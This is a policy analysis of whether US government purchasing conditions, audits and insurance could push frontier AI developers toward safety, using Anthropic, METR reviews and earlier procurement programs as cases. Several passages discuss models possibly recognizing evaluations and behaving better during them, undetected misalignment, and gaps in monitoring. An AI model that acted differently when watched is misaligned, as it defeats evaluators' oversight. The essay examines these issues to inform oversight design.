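Nobody has measured whether a purchasing condition made an AI model safer, so any forecast depends on how closely the market for frontier AI (the most capable models) resembles the markets researchers have studied. Contract ceilings, company revenue and assessors' verdicts are on record, but how developers would respond to a safety condition has to be inferred.

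### The proposals

Schoemaker's *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* looked to cybersecurity purchasing rules for lessons soon after President Biden's order on AI. *The Federal Government's Power of the Purse* (Quay-de la Vallee, Shetty and Laird, 2024) proposed purchasing policies to support responsible use of AI. Newer proposals extend to how developers build and release their models.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, made the most specific proposal in a May letter to President Trump (ARI, 2026). To stay eligible for federal contracts, a large developer would have to complete a safety evaluation and receive approval before releasing a model. The evaluation would cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, and possibly other dangers, such as models that deceive their overseers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation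 (CAISI), a federal office that already tests models by agreement with developers, would help write the evaluation methods.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends making independent safety and security audits a condition of government purchasing, with especially strong requirements in fields such as health and defense. It also recommends requiring frontier AI companies to hold insurance that explicitly covers AI-related risks.

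Purchasing conditions are attractive partly because the government can impose them quickly. *Kicking the Tires* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argued for voluntary vetting and found it unclear what law would let the president make vetting compulsory. But Hickok points out that a customer can turn its preferences into contract terms without a new law.

The government may already have a stronger way to influence developers than purchasing conditions. In August, ARI (2026) wrote that the administration was regularly preventing the release of frontier models on unspecified criteria, and called for minimum federal standards for developers' safety frameworks. Developers can hardly prepare to meet criteria they don't know, so a published purchasing condition could still give them clearer guidance.

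### How much government business matters

The contracts at stake in ARI's proposal look small next to a leading developer's revenue, although Reuters' *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts* (2026) described them as lucrative. Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $25 million a quarter. The company reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier.

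| Government business | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Average winner's green contracts in the US recycled-content program | The firm's revenue | 0.04% |
| Maximum under Anthropic's Pentagon agreement | Anthropic's revenue, third quarter of 2026 | 0.15% |
| Maximum under Anthropic's Pentagon agreement | Anthropic's revenue, third quarter of 2025 | 1.8% |
| Government spending on maintenance and repair construction | All US spending on such work | 26% |

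The Pentagon's possible share of Anthropic's revenue fell by a factor of twelve in a year because that revenue grew so fast. The calculation uses a ceiling on Pentagon spending, not the actual amount, and the Pentagon has since excluded the company. The calculation also omits civilian agencies and sales through partners, for which no total seems to be public. But even if all government sales came to ten times the ceiling, they would be only 1.5% of revenue.

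That much revenue could cover an audit or some extra security staff, but not a long delay. Anthropic took in about $185 million a day in the third quarter. If a safety review delayed a new model and the delay cost the company 1% of its revenue, the lost sales would exceed the agreement's yearly maximum in less than eight weeks.

A condition could still work even if the government accounts for only a small share of a developer's sales. The winners of green contracts sold even less to the government relative to their size, and their emission intensity still fell by about 5%. However, something other than the contracts may explain part of that fall. Cutting emissions can also save a firm money on fuel, while a developer gets no comparable saving from holding back a model.

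Selling to the government also affects a supplier's reputation with other customers. Anthropic's IPO prospectus warns that government attitudes may hurt its ties with customers (Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows*, 2026). Companies routinely include such warnings, but this one has some basis in how Anthropic's customers reacted to its break with the Pentagon. Hickok argues that every other frontier developer saw the consequences of defying the government, and that the largest contractors usually follow the government's signals.

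That experience is a poor guide to an ordinary safety condition. The threat to Anthropic's private sales came mostly from the government's wider ban, which a California court found unlawful. A developer that declined a safety condition would normally lose only the sale and any prestige from approval. Anthropic also kept its two limits when it risked losing far more than one contract.

Competition makes developers even less willing to accept a condition that slows them down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as committing Anthropic to having outside evaluators work inside the company, but not to slowing its development unless the whole industry does the same. A purchasing condition applies only to developers that want government business, so it gives a cautious developer little assurance that its rivals will slow down too.

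### What an inspector can measure

A buyer can check a claim about recycled fiber against the paper mill's purchasing and production records, and FedRAMP could send a provider a message to find out whether it read its email. Some AI safety conditions would be nearly as easy to check. The table sorts four possible conditions by how an inspector might test them, based on judgment rather than results from any program.

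| Condition on the developer | Possible check |
|---|---|
| Restrict access to model weights | Inspect access records and try to break in |
| Report serious incidents within a set time | Compare the reports with the company's own logs |
| Run agreed tests before release | Repeat a sample of the tests |
| Keep the risk of catastrophic harm low | No agreed measurement, so experts must weigh the evidence |

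METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the dangers of advanced AI, has tried to assess the last kind of claim. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm. Misalignment here means a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

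In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's best guess in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They could not confirm that alignment training or safeguards would have kept the risk low in more capable models. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that a higher risk would have been detected.

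The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Even so, examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A government buyer that read only the public version would have thought better of the safeguards than the reviewers did.

More access resolved some questions but not all. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive private data about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If a contract had used that threshold as its pass mark, the supplier and the assessor could have given the buyer different answers.

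The buyer also could not easily have settled the matter by checking METR's work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. A contract could give government reviewers access to that evidence, but they would still be uncertain, because much of it had several plausible interpretations even for the people who saw it.

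A further problem is that an AI model, unlike recycled paper, might recognize a test and behave better during it. Anthropic's report lists as a limitation that the company's models may recognize evaluations more often than it believes. Factories in Gujarat could likewise run their pollution controls on the day an auditor came, but a model's behavior might change even if the developer is honest and the assessor gives no warning.

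A buyer therefore has a stronger basis for requiring particular safeguards and tests than for requiring a "safe" model. But a developer could comply only on paper, by running every test, filing the results and releasing the model whatever they showed. ARI's go-ahead would close that gap because it would depend on the results. Officials would then have to decide a question about which METR has remained uncertain even with private data.

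### Who would do the checking

CMMC needed enough assessors for nearly 80,000 contractors. Frontier AI has far fewer companies to examine, but examining them requires rare skills and deep access. A single organization, METR, has already covered several of these companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot that assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

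In October, Anthropic began giving METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team has. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Evaluators Employee-Level Access* (Akinai, 2026, in Japanese) reports that six METR staff have this access. If ten developers, a number chosen only for illustration, each needed six assessors, they would need 60, less than a tenth of the 633 assessors certified for CMMC in late 2025. Finding those 60 could still be hard, because AI companies want to hire them too.

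*Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) notes that the arrangement raises questions about independence. An earlier piece, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), answers no, arguing that METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR acknowledges the ties and says it shares a research center with some AI company staff. Gyges suggests that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

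METR's record answers part of this criticism. In May, METR (2026) published its finding that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its own conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. This shows that METR does not simply approve whatever it receives. But its access is still not secure, because an assessor that needs the company's permission could lose access by being harsh, even if it takes no fee.

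A purchasing condition could fix that weakness by guaranteeing the assessor's access, so that a developer could not withdraw it without risking the sale. The government could also pay assessors from a central fund, as the researchers did in Gujarat. Random assignment would be harder to copy, because it works only if there are several competent assessors.

Government testers would avoid the conflict of interest that arises when a supplier pays its own assessor, but they could have a different one. ARI proposes that reviewers step aside when their agency is in a lawsuit or contract dispute with the developer. Anthropic's suit against the Pentagon also named the Commerce Department, according to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), and CAISI is part of that department. A strict version of ARI's rule might therefore have barred CAISI, the government's main AI tester, from testing Anthropic's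 models while the case was active.

Insurance would add a checker with a different incentive, since an insurer that underestimates the risk loses money. The buyer could also easily verify that a policy exists. But an insurer's losses stop at the policy's limit, so it has little reason to prevent a disaster that would cost far more. Some insurers may not want to offer coverage at all. *Frontier AI Auditing* urges governments to settle insurers' requests about exclusions (terms that leave a risk out of a policy).

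### Whether an agency could refuse

FedRAMP authorized Microsoft's GCC High despite its reviewers' doubts because agencies already relied on the service. But agencies dropped Anthropic quickly, which suggests they can replace an AI model fairly easily when a rival's model is about as good.

The example has limits because the government excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for failing a safety test, and other suppliers were available. Even so, officials were showing interest in Anthropic's new Mythos model within two months. Governments probably find it hardest to refuse a model when it is well ahead of the rest, which may also be when a safety review matters most.

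Strict conditions could make that problem worse by driving suppliers away. FAI objected that GSA's draft AI clause would probably shrink the pool of suppliers, slow updates and raise prices. A government with two suppliers would find it harder to reject one than a government with five would. FAI accepted some conditions, but it wanted a simpler baseline for all contracts that left out requirements for particular uses.

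ARI's proposal has an advantage over the way FedRAMP handled GCC High, because the review would come before release. Agencies would not yet depend on the new model, even if they used an older one from the same company. Refusing the new one would deny them an improvement rather than a working service, as long as the developer kept the older version running. The government could require that in the contract.

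This advantage disappears if officials make exceptions for models they badly want. GAO had a similar worry about CMMC waivers. A developer that expects a waiver for its best model has little reason to delay that model for a test.

### Safeguards that stay with the government's copy

California's green building standard spread to private developers, while FedRAMP's older authorization route often led suppliers to build a separate service for government. An AI safety condition could change what suppliers sell to everyone or only what they sell to government, depending on which part of the system it affects.

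A filter that blocks certain requests, or a monitor that scores them, can run on only one customer's deployment. Anthropic already sells the government a version of Claude with different safeguards from its commercial one. FAI warned that GSA's draft would force suppliers to make more such federal-only versions. If a purchasing condition led to a federal-only version, commercial customers would not benefit from it directly.

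Changes made during training are more likely to reach everyone. Training is expensive, so a developer has a strong financial reason to sell one model to many customers. If a pre-release evaluation revealed a dangerous ability and the developer retrained the model to remove it, the government and the public would get the same improvement. ARI's proposal would work this way because the go-ahead applies to the model's release, not just its delivery to an agency. A developer could still weaken the effect by giving one version extra training.

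Security depends on protecting every copy of the weights. If a developer keeps three copies of a model and protects only the government's copy to a military standard, a thief could steal one of the others and run an identical model. The security framework that Congress ordered in section 1513 would therefore do much more good if it covered a developer's whole operation.

Even then, a condition on products would miss models that the developer uses but does not sell. Anthropic's *Risk Report* argues that catastrophic harm from some kinds of misalignment is more likely to come from use inside the company than from customers' use. METR's pilot concerned agents inside developers for a similar reason. ARI suggests that reviews could also cover high-impact internal use, and that incidents be reported whether or not a model has been released. An audit of the developer could cover both, unlike a test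 of the version delivered to an agency.

Spillovers can also be harmful. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, criticized a term in GSA's draft rules that would have stopped AI systems from refusing government requests because of a supplier's own policies. It concluded that a company might have to disable its safeguards. The harm would be limited if the company did this only in a government version, but if it retrained its main model to refuse less, every customer would get the weaker safeguards.

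### Small developers

ARI would apply its review to developers that spent at least $100 million on computing for frontier training in the past 12 months, or that earn at least $500 million a year from AI. It would count affiliated companies together, so a developer could not avoid review by splitting itself up. The group says this would spare "small tech" developers.

An audit requirement would probably burden small AI companies more than large ones. If a hypothetical audit cost $1 million, it would take 0.2% of revenue at a company with $500 million in revenue and 20% at a startup with $5 million. CMMC does not exempt small firms that handle controlled information.

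The threshold would exempt a developer that spends $90 million on training and earns $400 million, however dangerous its model. ARI prefers to select developers by their spending or revenue because limits based on a model's characteristics may become obsolete, but a fixed dollar limit can become obsolete too. If the cost of training a model with given abilities keeps falling, a developer will eventually be able to build today's most dangerous models for less than $100 million.

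A small company might also build on a large developer's model, for example to sort medical records for a veterans' hospital. ARI's review would cover the original model if its developer met the threshold, but not what the small company added. *Frontier AI Auditing* would set stricter requirements for such high-stakes uses. Those could cover the gap, but they might also require the small company to supply evidence that only the original developer has. Experience with flow-down under CMMC suggests that large contractors might then demand audits from small suppliers that don't need them.

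A purchasing condition would not reach developers that don't sell to the government, however large they are. *Frontier AI Auditing* concedes this about its own recommendations and says that insurers, investors and business customers may or may not fill the gap. If a developer publishes its model's weights, agencies could also use the model through another company without the developer signing a federal contract. The condition would then bind the company that runs the model, which may be able to add a filter but did not control the original training.
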